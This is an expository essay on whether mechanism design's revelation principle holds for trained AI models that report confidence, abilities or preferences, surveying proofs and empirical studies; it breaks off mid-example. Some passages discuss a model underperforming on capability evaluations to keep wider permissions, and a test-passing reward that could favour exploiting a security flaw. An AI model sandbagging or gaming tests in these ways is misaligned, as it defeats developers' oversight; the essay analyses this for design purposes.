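# Does the revelation principle hold when the reporting agent is a learned model?

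## The revelation principle, its proof and its premises

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have private information. An auctioneer, for example, does not know what the bidders would pay, nor a government how much each town values a new bridge. The theorem narrows the rule-writer's choice among the endless possible procedures, from sealed bids to rounds of haggling. If a procedure produces some outcome when all the participants act in their own best interest, the rule-writer can produce the same outcome by asking them for their private information and setting the consequences so that each does best by telling the truth.

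Economists proved the revelation principle with reports from rational people and firms in mind. AI developers now ask trained models for similar reports, such as how sure they are of an answer and what they can do. Whether the principle covers these reports depends on what its proof uses, and the proof is short enough to go through line by line.

### The vocabulary

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that a designer fixes in advance to turn agents' messages into an outcome and rewards. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, he described a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which a rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

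An agent's *type* is everything it privately knows that is relevant to its choices. For a bidder in a simple auction, this can be one number, the most she would pay. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns a message to every type the agent might have. If a bidder's strategy is to bid half of what a painting is worth to her, and it is worth 60 dollars to her, her message is "30 dollars".

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best whatever the others do. A *Bayes–Nash* equilibrium is weaker because each strategy only has to be best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others play their equilibrium strategies.

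In a *direct mechanism*, the only message an agent can send is a claim about its type, which may be false. All other mechanisms, such as an auction with bids or an exchange over several rounds, are *indirect*. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting the true type is an optimal choice for every type, in either the dominant-strategy or the Bayes–Nash sense.

### What the theorem states

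The first version came out of the theory of voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, set out to prove that no significant voting system free of chance can rule out strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better result by misrepresenting her preferences. The proof goes through "game forms", which are games before anyone has attached utilities to the outcomes. A voting scheme, as Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the definition, is a game form joined to rules that turn each voter's preference ordering into a move. Joining strategies to a game in this way is the whole trick of the revelation principle. In its dominant-strategy form the principle reads:

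*If a mechanism has a dominant-strategy equilibrium, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy.*

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, prove this as a theorem about any mechanism in which every type of every agent has a dominant strategy. Few mechanisms are so obliging, and in the late 1970s several economists independently extended the principle to the weaker kind of equilibrium. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin were among them, and so was Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1979. The Bayesian form reads:

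*If a mechanism has a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes in which telling the truth is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.*

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that, under this extension, a planner cannot construct the mechanism without knowing what probabilities the agents assign to one another's characteristics.

### The simulation argument

Both forms have the same proof. The designer plays each agent's old strategy for it, using the type it reports.

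1. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria. Write g for the rule that turns messages into an outcome, and s(t) for the message that an agent of type t sends in this equilibrium.
2. Build a new, direct mechanism. The designer asks each agent for its type. When an agent reports r, the designer works out s(r), the message that type r would have sent, and enters it into the old mechanism on the agent's behalf. The rule g then produces the outcome.
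3. If everyone reports truthfully, the designer enters exactly the messages that the agents would have sent themselves, so the outcome is the old one.
4. Suppose an agent of type t lies and reports r. The designer enters s(r) in place of s(t). But the agent could have sent s(r) in the old mechanism too, and it did not gain by doing so, because s(t) was its best message. The lie gains nothing here either.

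The fourth step is a single inequality. Let u(t, x) be the payoff of type t from outcome x, and hold the other agents' messages at their equilibrium values. Then

u(t, g(s(t), others)) ≥ u(t, g(s(r), others)) for every t and r.

This inequality means that s is an equilibrium strategy in the old mechanism, and also that an agent in the new mechanism does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. In the Bayesian form, both sides are averages over the other agents' types, while in the dominant-strategy form the inequality holds for every message the others might send.

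*Mechanism Design*, two chapters from a doctoral dissertation, compares the construction to an interface layer wrapped around the old mechanism, like the proxy agents that bid on eBay for their users. The chapters also specify that the result holds when agents are perfectly strategic, with unbounded rationality, a condition that shorter statements often omit.

Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) give an example with dominant strategies. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid, a bidder who values the object at v wants to win exactly when twice the highest rival bid is below v, so she should bid v/2 whatever the others do. Suppose the designer instead asks bidders for their values and enters half of each as a bid. The winner then pays twice half of the second-highest reported value, which equals that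 value. This is the ordinary second-price auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy.

### A first-price auction

The ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, needs the Bayesian form of the revelation principle. Suppose two bidders want a painting, and the higher bid wins. Each knows her own value v, a number between 0 and 1, but knows only that her rival's value is equally likely to be any number in that range. A bidder who bids v gains nothing even if she wins, so each has a reason to bid less.

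How much less? Suppose the rival bids half her value. A bid of b, for b up to 1/2, then beats her whenever her value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. The expected payoff is the margin times the chance of winning:

(v − b) × 2b.

This expression rises until b = v/2 and falls afterwards, so bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same. The pair of strategies is therefore a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

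To build the direct mechanism, the designer asks each bidder for her value and enters half of it as her bid. If the rival is truthful, a report of r wins with probability r and costs r/2 when it wins, so a bidder with value v expects

(v − r/2) × r.

A bidder whose value is 0.6 expects a profit of (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.18 if she reports it truthfully. If she reports 0.8, she wins more often, but the designer now bids 0.4 for her, which cuts her margin from 0.3 to 0.2 and her expected profit to 0.16. If she reports 0.4, her margin is larger but she wins less often, and she again expects 0.16. Telling the truth is best for her only because the designer now does the shading she used to do herself, and the painting goes to the same person at the same price as before.

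### Agents that report and then act

Many agents also act after they report, as when a manager describes the state of the firm and then chooses whether to work hard. Myerson extended the principle to this case in 1982. His prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007), explains the extension using a trustworthy mediator. Each agent confidentially reports its type to the mediator, who then recommends an action to each. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

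In this proof, the mediator simulates the agents' actions as well as their reports. Given the true types, it computes the reports, honest or not, that the agents would have sent in the old mechanism, and what that mechanism would have told each of them to do. It then computes what each agent would actually have done, including any disobedience, and recommends that action. An agent that could gain by deviating from this plan could also have gained by deviating from its equilibrium strategy in the old mechanism, which contradicts the definition of equilibrium. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The incentive constraints are more demanding than in the auction because an agent can both lie and choose whatever action goes best with the lie.

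A trading example from the same lecture, with reports only, shows how economists use the principle. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer at either $100 or $20, and each value has probability one half. A mediator proposes to split the difference whenever the buyer's value is higher. This plan is not incentive compatible, because a seller with value $0 expects 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30 from honesty and 0.5 × $90 = $45 from claiming a value of $80. Myerson then looks for plans that treat the two traders alike and give neither a reason to lie. Under these plans, when only one trader is eager to deal (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the two trade with probability at most 5/6, so a trade that would benefit both fails to happen at least one time in twelve. By the revelation principle, this limit applies to every symmetric bargaining procedure that leaves neither trader worse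 off.

The calculation also depends on confidentiality. If the seller learned that the buyer had reported a value of $100, a seller with value $0 could expect about $67 (5/6 × $80) from lying and only $50 from reporting honestly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a direct mechanism with the same outcomes exists. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that this mechanism need not be simple, fast or even computable, and that "truthful" only means truthful about what the agent is asked to report. Finding the best truthful mechanism can also be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, show that without payments or randomisation the problem is NP-complete even with two agents, so no known method stays fast as the number of types grows. Linear programming solves the problem if the designer may randomise.

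The blog post *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014) lists three practical reasons to avoid direct mechanisms: a full type may be too complex to communicate, agents may care about privacy, and they may not trust the operator to use their answers as announced.

The designer also has to know the old equilibrium strategy in order to play it for the bidders. In the auction above, halving is right for two bidders with evenly spread values. With a third bidder of the same kind, the equilibrium bid rises to two thirds of the value. If the designer kept halving the reports, bidders would still be asked for their true values but could profit by lying. If the other two are truthful, a bidder with value 0.6 expects (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.6² = 0.108 from reporting the truth and (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8² = 0.128 from reporting 0.8.

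The theorem does not establish that truthful reporting is the only equilibrium of the direct mechanism. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) states that the standard principle does not constrain the other equilibria.

### Learned reporters

A *learned reporter* is a trained model whose outputs serve as the reports. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights over many examples so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. The result is a function from inputs to outputs, which takes the place of the strategy s in the proof. Neither training nor the trained model has to list the possible messages and pick the best one.

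The simplest case is a model that answers a factual question and states its confidence, say 70 per cent. The type is whatever inside the model corresponds to a degree of belief, the message is the stated confidence, and the reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right. Because there is only one agent, equilibrium reduces to that agent's best choice.

Suppose the developer adds the stated number to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. If the model's belief is 0.7, a stated number r has expected reward 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, so the best report is 1. The simulation argument fixes this by having the developer treat every report above 0.5 as 1 and every other report as 0. Reporting 0.7 now has the same expected reward, 0.4, that reporting 1 had before, so truth is an optimal choice. The new mechanism is therefore incentive compatible,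 but it gives the model no reason to prefer reporting 0.7 over 0.9 or any other number above 0.5. Dasgupta and colleagues recognized in 1979 that the theorem requires truth to be a best answer but not the only one. This is a serious shortfall for a developer who wants to know the model's actual belief.

The other case is a model whose evaluation results determine what it is allowed to do. A developer might test whether the model can break into computer networks, for example, and give it fewer tools if it scores high. A model that benefits from wider permissions could therefore gain by underperforming. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, develops a theory of such relationships, in which monitoring can determine later permissions. Tian gives an AI agent a private type with four parts: its objective, its ability to carry out actions, its beliefs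 and its ability to obtain information. After reporting, the agent may learn more and then acts on its own, so the mechanism has to secure both honesty and obedience, as in Myerson's 1982 version. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting, with types that change over time and limits on what an agent can claim. The result still assumes that the agent picks the best available action after every possible report, and training may not produce such an agent.

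*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two of Meta's Llama language models, each bidding thirty times under rules that make truthful bidding optimal. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid anywhere from 75 to 100 and hit its true value once. The object went to the right bidder in every run, so the outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference. Thirty repeats at a single value are thin evidence about either model, but they show that a model may not bid truthfully even when the rules are incentive compatible.

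### The premises, as questions

Each premise of the proof can be put as a question about a particular model and a particular set of rules.

1. What is the type? The argument begins with an agent that has a definite type t and acts on it. For stated confidence, this means that there has to be some quantity in the model that deserves the name of its belief and that guides its answers.

2. What does the report cost? The inequality compares outcomes and nothing else. If working out the true type or writing it down takes effort that a shortcut would save, the cost belongs on the truthful side of the comparison and can tip it.

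3. Which lies are possible? When the designer enters s(r) for an agent that reported r, the proof takes for granted that the agent could have sent s(r) itself. A weak model cannot produce a strong model's test score. If the developer replaced the test with a question and simulated the score, a false claim would obtain for the weak model a result that it could never have reached in the test.

4. Does the report format fit? A direct mechanism needs a message for every type. Where the form has room for one number and the model's information is richer than that, there may be no true report to send.

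5. What is the whole reward? The payoff u has to include everything that depends on the report. A rule that makes honest confidence optimal on its own may stop doing so once human raters also reward answers that sound sure.

6. Is the strategy optimal? This is what carries the fourth step of the proof. If s(t) was not the best message for type t, the designer who simulates s reproduces the mistake, and an agent can gain by reporting a type for which s happens to choose better.

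7. Which equilibrium is reached? The theorem says that a truthful equilibrium exists, and it is a separate matter whether training ends there.

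## Deciding what the model's private information is

A bidder who knows what a painting is worth to her has a definite type, as the simulation argument requires. A haulage firm bidding for a delivery contract may not have one. To value the contract, it has to plan its routes with and without the extra delivery, and it may not have time to solve either problem exactly. The firm's private information could be the value it has computed so far, or everything it would use to compute a better one. How well the revelation principle holds depends heavily on which definition we use. The same choice of definition arises with a language model, which can answer at once or reason for many pages first.

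### Agents that have to work out their own preferences

The haulage example comes from Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, one of a series of papers from the early 2000s about "deliberative" agents, which must compute or gather information to learn their own preferences. Such an agent has three tools. An *anytime algorithm* gives an answer whenever the agent stops it, and gives better answers the longer it runs. A *performance profile* forecasts the results of further work, given the results so far. Larson and Sandholm's *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* represents this profile as a tree, so the forecast can depend on the whole path of earlier results. A *cost function* assigns a cost to each step of work.

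An agent with no rivals would use these tools to decide when to stop deliberating. Suppose a firm's current plan makes the contract worth 40, the profile predicts an average of 43 after another hour's planning, and the hour costs 2. The firm gains 1 on average by continuing. Here deliberation raises the contract's value, because a better plan makes it more profitable. The theory also covers deliberation that improves the estimate of a fixed value, as when a buyer researches whether a painting is a forgery.

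When an agent has rivals, its choice of what to compute becomes strategic, and Larson and Sandholm include that choice in the agent's strategy. *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* defines a strategy for a sealed-bid auction as a computation for every step before the deadline and a bid at the deadline, all depending on the results so far. A *deliberation equilibrium* is an equilibrium in these strategies. An agent may also work on a rival's valuation problem, which Larson and Sandholm call *strategic deliberation*. They found that this can benefit the agent even in ascending auctions, where the bidding reveals something about rivals' values without this extra computation.

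### The whole apparatus as the type

An agent's type is usually defined in terms of its preferences, which a deliberative agent may not know. In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm therefore propose defining the type as everything the agent uses to determine its preferences: its algorithms, performance profiles, cost function and the particular problem it faces, such as this week's list of deliveries.

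With this definition the revelation principle holds for both dominant-strategy and Bayes–Nash equilibria (Theorems 2 and 3 of *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*). The proof is the simulation argument with a cost term. In the old mechanism, an agent of type t chose the strategy s(t) because

u(t, g(s(t), others)) − cost(s(t)) ≥ u(t, g(s′, others)) − cost(s′) for every alternative s′.

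In the new mechanism, the designer asks the agent for t, runs the agent's algorithms as s(t) prescribes, submits the resulting bid, and charges the agent cost(s(t)).

The proof holds only if the designer knows what computing costs each agent, a condition it does not state. If the designer instead calculates the charge from a cost function the agent reports, a firm with expensive computers can claim to have cheap ones and pay less for the same work, which it could not do in the original mechanism.

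Larson and Sandholm see little value in their own theorem. The revelation principle holds in it only because the designer does all the agents' computing, so the designer needs enough computing power to solve every agent's valuation problem and then choose the outcome. Each agent must also describe its whole apparatus in one message, and sending that message would itself be a burden.

### A reported value as the type

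The alternative is for agents to keep their apparatus to themselves and report only values, whether final or provisional. Larson and Sandholm call such mechanisms *value-based* and look for one with four properties:

- *Non-deliberative*: the designer does not solve the agents' valuation problems for them. Every value-based mechanism has this property.
- *Deliberation-proof*: in equilibrium, no agent spends resources on working out another agent's value.
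- *Non-deceiving*: no agent has a reason to send a message that would convince an observer that its true value is impossible. An agent with a value of 50 may claim to value the object at more than 30, but not at more than 60.
- *Sensitive*: each agent can change the outcome by changing its strategy.

The task is trivial without the last property. Drawing the winner by lot gives nobody a reason to deceive or to study a rival, but the result doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

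By Theorem 5, no sensitive, value-based direct mechanism is deliberation-proof on all instances. Theorem 6 extends the result to mechanisms with several rounds, none of which can be both deliberation-proof and non-deceiving on all instances. A single combination of profiles and costs is enough for a mechanism to fail these conditions, so it may still work well for particular agents.

The second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction, shows what goes wrong. Two firms, A and B, bid for a delivery contract that is worth nothing to a firm without a route plan. Firm A can plan at almost no cost and will find that the contract is worth either 100 or 20 to it, with equal chances. For firm B the value will be 60 or 10, also with equal chances. B has to pay 4 to plan its own routes but only 1 to work out A's value. B can choose between these courses:

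- *Plan its own routes at once.* B makes a profit only if its own value is 60 and A's is 20, which happens one time in four. It then gains 60 − 20 = 40. The expected profit is 10 − 4 = 6.
- *Work out A's value first.* B pays 1. If A's value is 100, B stops there. If it is 20, B pays 4 for its own plan and has an even chance of gaining 40, which is worth 16 on average. The expected profit is 0.5 × 16 − 1 = 7.
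- *Stay out.* The profit is 0.

B does best by studying its rival first. Honest bidding is still optimal once B knows its value, but the auction's incentive compatibility concerns only the bid and has no bearing on what B chooses to find out beforehand. In general, if B's own plan costs K, the rival's value costs 1 to learn and the rival's value is high with probability p, then looking at the rival first beats planning at once when K is above 1/p. (Larson and Sandholm print a different lower bound, but their inequalities lead to this one.)

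Letting A signal early in the auction whether its value is high would not spare B the work of computing that value. Suppose B believes the signal and A's value is 20. If A signals honestly, B plans, and A wins only when B's value turns out to be 10. It then pays 10, so its expected profit is 5. If A instead signals a high value, B stays out and A gets the contract for nothing, a profit of 20, so A has a reason to deceive. If the signals do not reveal whether A's value is high, B must compute that value itself. The proof of Theorem 6 relies on this dilemma.

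Larson and Sandholm suggest relaxing one of the properties. Strategic deliberation seems to arise when some agents have much lower deliberation costs than others, so a mechanism might be deliberation-proof for agents of similar ability. The designer could also learn the agents' deliberation costs and performance profiles and tell them when to compute, without doing the computing for them. This second option looks practical for learned reporters, because developers often control how long a model reasons. The impossibility results matter when several models compete, for example for tasks or computing time, but do not apply to a single model reporting to its developer.

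### The weights as the type

No one else can run a person's mind, but a developer already has the model's weights, can run the model on any prompt with as much reasoning as the budget allows, and knows what the computation costs. The objections that Larson and Sandholm raised against their own theorem are therefore much weaker here. They did not write about trained models, so the analysis below extrapolates from their theorem.

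If the type is the weights together with the prompt and the amount of reasoning allowed, the revelation principle holds almost automatically, since the developer can run the model and enter its output into the original mechanism. But this gives the developer only what the model would have reported anyway. The model from the previous section has a belief of 0.7 but reports 1 because the reward favours extreme numbers, and running its weights produces 1 again. Handing over the weights, prompt and reasoning limit reveals the type completely and truthfully. The 0.7 may be encoded in the weights, but the theorem gives no method for finding it.

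In an auction, a bidder's type, such as 0.6, is private information that the designer knows how to interpret. If a model's private information is its weights, the developer can have all of it and still understand almost none of it. No reward for honesty can solve this problem of interpretation.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for internal representations. If they are right, it makes sense to ask what a model believes, but a developer would still need a way to read the answer from the weights. An outside regulator has a further problem because a company could hand over a different model's weights, which makes the company the agent with a reason to misreport.

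### Abilities, preferences and beliefs as the type

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, choose a type that describes a model's behaviour and leaves out its internal workings. It has four parts:

- the set of actions the agent can carry out
- a payoff for each action in each state of the world
- the agent's beliefs about which state it is in
- an information structure, which gives the probability of each signal the agent may later receive in each state.

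Imagine a model that repairs software, where the state is whether a program contains a security flaw. The model's actions might include patching the flaw and, if it can, exploiting it. Its payoff might depend on whether the program passes the tests, not on whether it is safe. The model might initially believe there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw. Its information structure might be a scan that raises an alarm for 90 per cent of flawed programs and 5 per cent of sound ones.

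This type is close to Tian's. Two models with entirely different weights have the same type if these four parts match. A developer who learned the type would know what to expect from the model, knowledge that the weights alone do not provide.

In return, Bergemann and colleagues have to assume that the agent knows its type before it communicates. Larson and Sandholm's haulage firm did not, and a model may not know whether it can do a task until it tries. The assumption is less demanding because Bergemann and colleagues count test scores, proposed actions and behaviour during training as reports, so a model can reveal an ability by passing a test even if it could not have described it. They prove a revelation principle for these types, with limits on which types a model can imitate.

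The payoff function is the most contentious part, and there are three readings of what it would mean for a model to have one. On a literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. These may be hard to identify, because a model first learns to predict text and is then trained further with complicated rewards. On an as-if reading, preferences are only a compact description of coherent choices, and nothing inside the model needs to correspond to them. Bergemann and colleagues also offer a normative reading, in which coherent preferences are a benchmark that strong systems competing in markets can be expected to meet, because others could make money by exploiting inconsistent choices.

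The as-if reading can be tested, since it requires choices consistent enough for one payoff function to describe them. Bergemann and colleagues cite two studies of this consistency. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when allocating budgets. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models made more transitive choices, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C. Bergemann and colleagues add that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their own results may hold only for a given prompt.

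### Do current models have stable preferences?

Some studies found considerable stability in models' choices. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on choices between films. They nearly always repeated their answers when the randomness in their output was set to zero, but that setting is meant to produce repetition. The stronger evidence is that, for the four larger models, rankings from differently worded questions had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested thirty models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Relabelling the options made almost no difference to most models at the study's reference time horizons. However, changing how the scenario was framed moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage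 points and others' hardly at all.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that differ in the amount of one desirable feature, and had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with a single payoff function should choose the ladder outcome at least as often when it improves. Across 16 model configurations, this held on average for 59.5 per cent of the pairings of a ladder with an unrelated outcome. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for a version of GLM-4.5 with pretraining only to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

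The test fails a model for a single small dip across seven versions, but it passes a model whose choices never respond to the improvement, and Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. Despite the failures, the models did have tendencies. A simple statistical model predicted unseen choices much better with the real positions on the ladder than with shuffled ones. But the models' choices often lacked the exact ordering that a payoff function requires.

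Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 per cent and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes by 17 to 33 points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7. For a developer choosing how to define the type, this means the preferences a model reports can depend on how long it deliberates, as they do for the haulage firm.

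Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven open-weight models and found that, in nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking could not explain such inconsistencies. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit, for example, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If an agent's choices really ran in a circle like this, it would have no best message in a mechanism that let it pick any of the three outcomes, so the fourth step of the simulation argument could not be applied.

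Chawla and colleagues explain the circles as a mixture of several internally consistent rankings. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly the maximum of five that their method allowed. The same pattern appeared in questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings by population and 41st in the dominant one. A model may therefore have no single belief about a simple fact, let alone a single set of values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these rankings and that correlated errors could produce similar patterns.

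The order of presentation matters too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compared five models' rankings of moral principles across six groups of cases. When the order changed, GPT-5.2 kept its ranking in three of the six groups, a DeepSeek model in one and the other three models in none.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Their results support a stable type as a reasonable assumption for some models on some subjects. A developer who wants to rely on that assumption should check it by varying the wording, the order of the options and the amount of reasoning.

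### Truthfulness without a stable type

If a model fails that check, it is no longer clear what a true report would be. The type could be defined separately for each prompt, which fits Bergemann and colleagues' remark that their results may be conditional on the prompt. A report is then true if it matches what the model would do under the same prompt. But developers usually ask for a report in one setting and use it in another. The inequality in the simulation argument has the same type t on both sides, so if the type changes between the report and its consequences, an honest report about the first setting gives no assurance about the second.

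The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues describe suggests another definition. Economists already treat a bidder's type as a random draw, and a developer could treat a model's current ranking the same way, as a draw from its several rankings. A true report would reveal the ranking active at the time. The revelation principle would apply only if that ranking stayed active until the outcome arrived. Chawla and colleagues' statistical model draws a new ranking for every comparison, so their results don't show whether a ranking ever lasts through a conversation.

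The model could also report the spread of its answers, for instance that it would call Denver larger than another city in 40 per cent of attempts. The developer can check this by asking the question many times. A report that passes the check is true of the model's behaviour, though not necessarily of any belief behind it.

For questions of fact, the developer can check the model's answer against the world without specifying a type. Denver's population does not depend on which ranking the model uses, so a reward for accuracy is well defined even if the model has no settled belief. But this check alone cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believed something different.

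## Costing the truthful report: computation and communication

The haulage firm had to pay to find out what a contract was worth. Even an agent that knows its type exactly has to express it in a message, and someone has to compute an outcome from the messages. The simulation argument ignores the resources that both steps require. When these are counted, a complete and truthful report can take the agent more effort than it is worth, or leave the designer with a problem that no known method solves in reasonable time.

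### Games in which programs have costs

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, build the cost of computation into the game itself. In their *machine games*, each player chooses a program instead of a strategy. The program takes the player's type as input and produces an action, and a *complexity function* assigns a number to that run of the program. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or even the trouble of replacing a familiar strategy. A player's payoff then has the form

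u(types, actions, complexities).

A set of programs, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player can increase its expected payoff, averaged over the types it might have, by switching to a different program.

The averaging matters, as one of their examples shows. A player receives a random odd number about a hundred binary digits long and can declare it prime, declare it composite or play safe. A correct declaration earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000 and playing safe earns 1. The game deducts 2 for testing the number, so a player who tests nets 0. It deducts nothing for a program that always prints the same answer. Only about 3 per cent of odd numbers this size are prime, but a player who always declares "composite" still loses about 27 on average. Playing safe is therefore the best program on average. Yet for any particular number, some program happens to print the right answer without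 testing and earns 2.

In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type that can occur. The simulation argument relies on this when comparing messages type by type. But in a machine game, an agent can run the best possible program and still send a suboptimal message for its type.

### Ten bits or a thousand

The revelation principle itself fails in another of their examples. Two players each hold a string of n bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. Each player earns 1 if it correctly guesses which case holds and has sent fewer than k + 2 bits, and 0 otherwise.

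With n = 1,000 and k = 9, a player can send at most ten bits. Two different strings agree in at most nine places, so they differ somewhere in their first ten bits. A mediator can therefore ask each player for those ten bits, compare them and announce the answer. Both players earn 1, and neither can do better.

A direct mechanism would require each player to report all 1,000 bits. A player who complies earns 0, whatever the mediator does with the report. A player who stays silent and guesses the likelier case would be right at least half the time and expect at least 0.5. Full reporting is therefore never an equilibrium. If the designer forced the players to send everything, both would earn 0.

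The simulation argument fails when messages are costly to send. The old equilibrium guarantees only that s(t) was the best of the old messages for type t, given the cost of sending each one. Truth is optimal in the new mechanism only if reporting t is the agent's best choice given the costs of reporting whole types, and the old equilibrium doesn't constrain those costs.

In the ten-bit mechanism, every bit the players send is true, and they send no more than the decision requires. The example therefore counts against complete reports but not against honest partial ones.

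Computation costs can also remove the equilibrium that the proof starts from. Halpern and Pass consider a version of rock-paper-scissors that subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for playing a fixed move and 2 for randomising. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the deduction and has a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either, because at least one player would gain by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no extra deduction.

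They discuss a weakness in their own framework. If one can choose any complexity function, one can make almost any behaviour optimal by assigning high enough costs to the alternatives. Costs therefore explain a model's reports only if someone has measured them independently.

The length of a report matters to a trained model only when developers subtract a penalty for it from the reward or cap the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Suppose the penalty is 0.0005 per token and a developer asks for every assumption behind an answer. The full list takes 2,000 tokens and a summary takes 200, so the penalties are 1.0 and 0.1. If graders give the full list 0.5 more than the summary, training still favours the summary by 0.4. A reader might then think the model is concealing assumptions, when it has only learned to avoid the length penalty. The developer can often prevent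 this by exempting the report from the penalty or by asking only for the part on which the decision depends.

### Asking in steps

A designer who does not know in advance which part of a report matters can find out by asking in steps. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, proved that this can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear in the size of the problem. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) credits them with observing that the textbook conversion to a direct mechanism, in which everyone reveals everything at once, can increase communication exponentially.

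*The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) has an example that shows how much longer a full report can be than a short exchange. A manager wants one of k possible results, and an expert knows which of k actions brings about each result. Let k be 1,024. The manager can name the result she wants in 10 bits, and the expert can name the action in another 10. If the expert has to report everything he knows before hearing the question, he must describe a complete one-to-one matching of actions to results, which takes about 8,770 bits. Doubling k adds two bits to the exchange and more than doubles the length of the full report.

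But steps do not always help. In a combinatorial auction, bidders compete for bundles of items, and a bidder may value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its items' separate values. A full report therefore needs one number for each of the 2^L − 1 bundles that L items can form. With 30 items, that is more than a billion numbers. A model writing a hundred numbers a second would take about four months to finish, and with 40 items it would take about 350 years.

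*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) showed that auction designers cannot, in general, avoid this by asking about a few bundles in each round, as many had hoped. To be sure that an allocation is the best one, an observer has to know prices at which each bidder would choose the bundle it gets. Any procedure that always finds the best allocation therefore reveals such prices. With two bidders whose valuations can take any form, this means a price for every bundle, so the procedure communicates at least as much as a full report from one of them. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items as a single lot takes an exponential number of bits. Both results hold even if the bidders are honest.

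Knowing something about the valuations beforehand can reduce the communication a designer needs. If the items are substitutes in a strict technical sense, Nisan and Segal find the best allocation with a number of messages that grows only polynomially. If the items are identical, finding the exact best allocation takes L numbers, but getting within any chosen percentage of it takes a number of bits proportional to log L. A developer who can accept an approximate answer may therefore need a much shorter report.

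### What incentives add to the bill

Selfish agents can require more communication than honest ones. Fadel and Segal call the difference the "communication cost of selfishness", and their smallest example shows why it arises.

An object should go to whichever of two people values it more. Ann's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ben's lies anywhere between 0 and 5. Ann reports her value in two bits, and Ben replies with one bit that settles who gets the object. Three bits suffice if both are honest. Now suppose that honesty has to be *ex post* incentive compatible, meaning that it must remain Ann's best choice even if she learns Ben's value. Ann then has to face a price that her own report cannot influence. Ben's single bit reveals nothing about his value beyond who wins, so the price has to be a fixed number p. No number works:

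- If Ann's value is 3 and Ben's is 3.5, she should lose. By claiming 4 she wins and gains 3 − p, so she lies whenever p is below 3.
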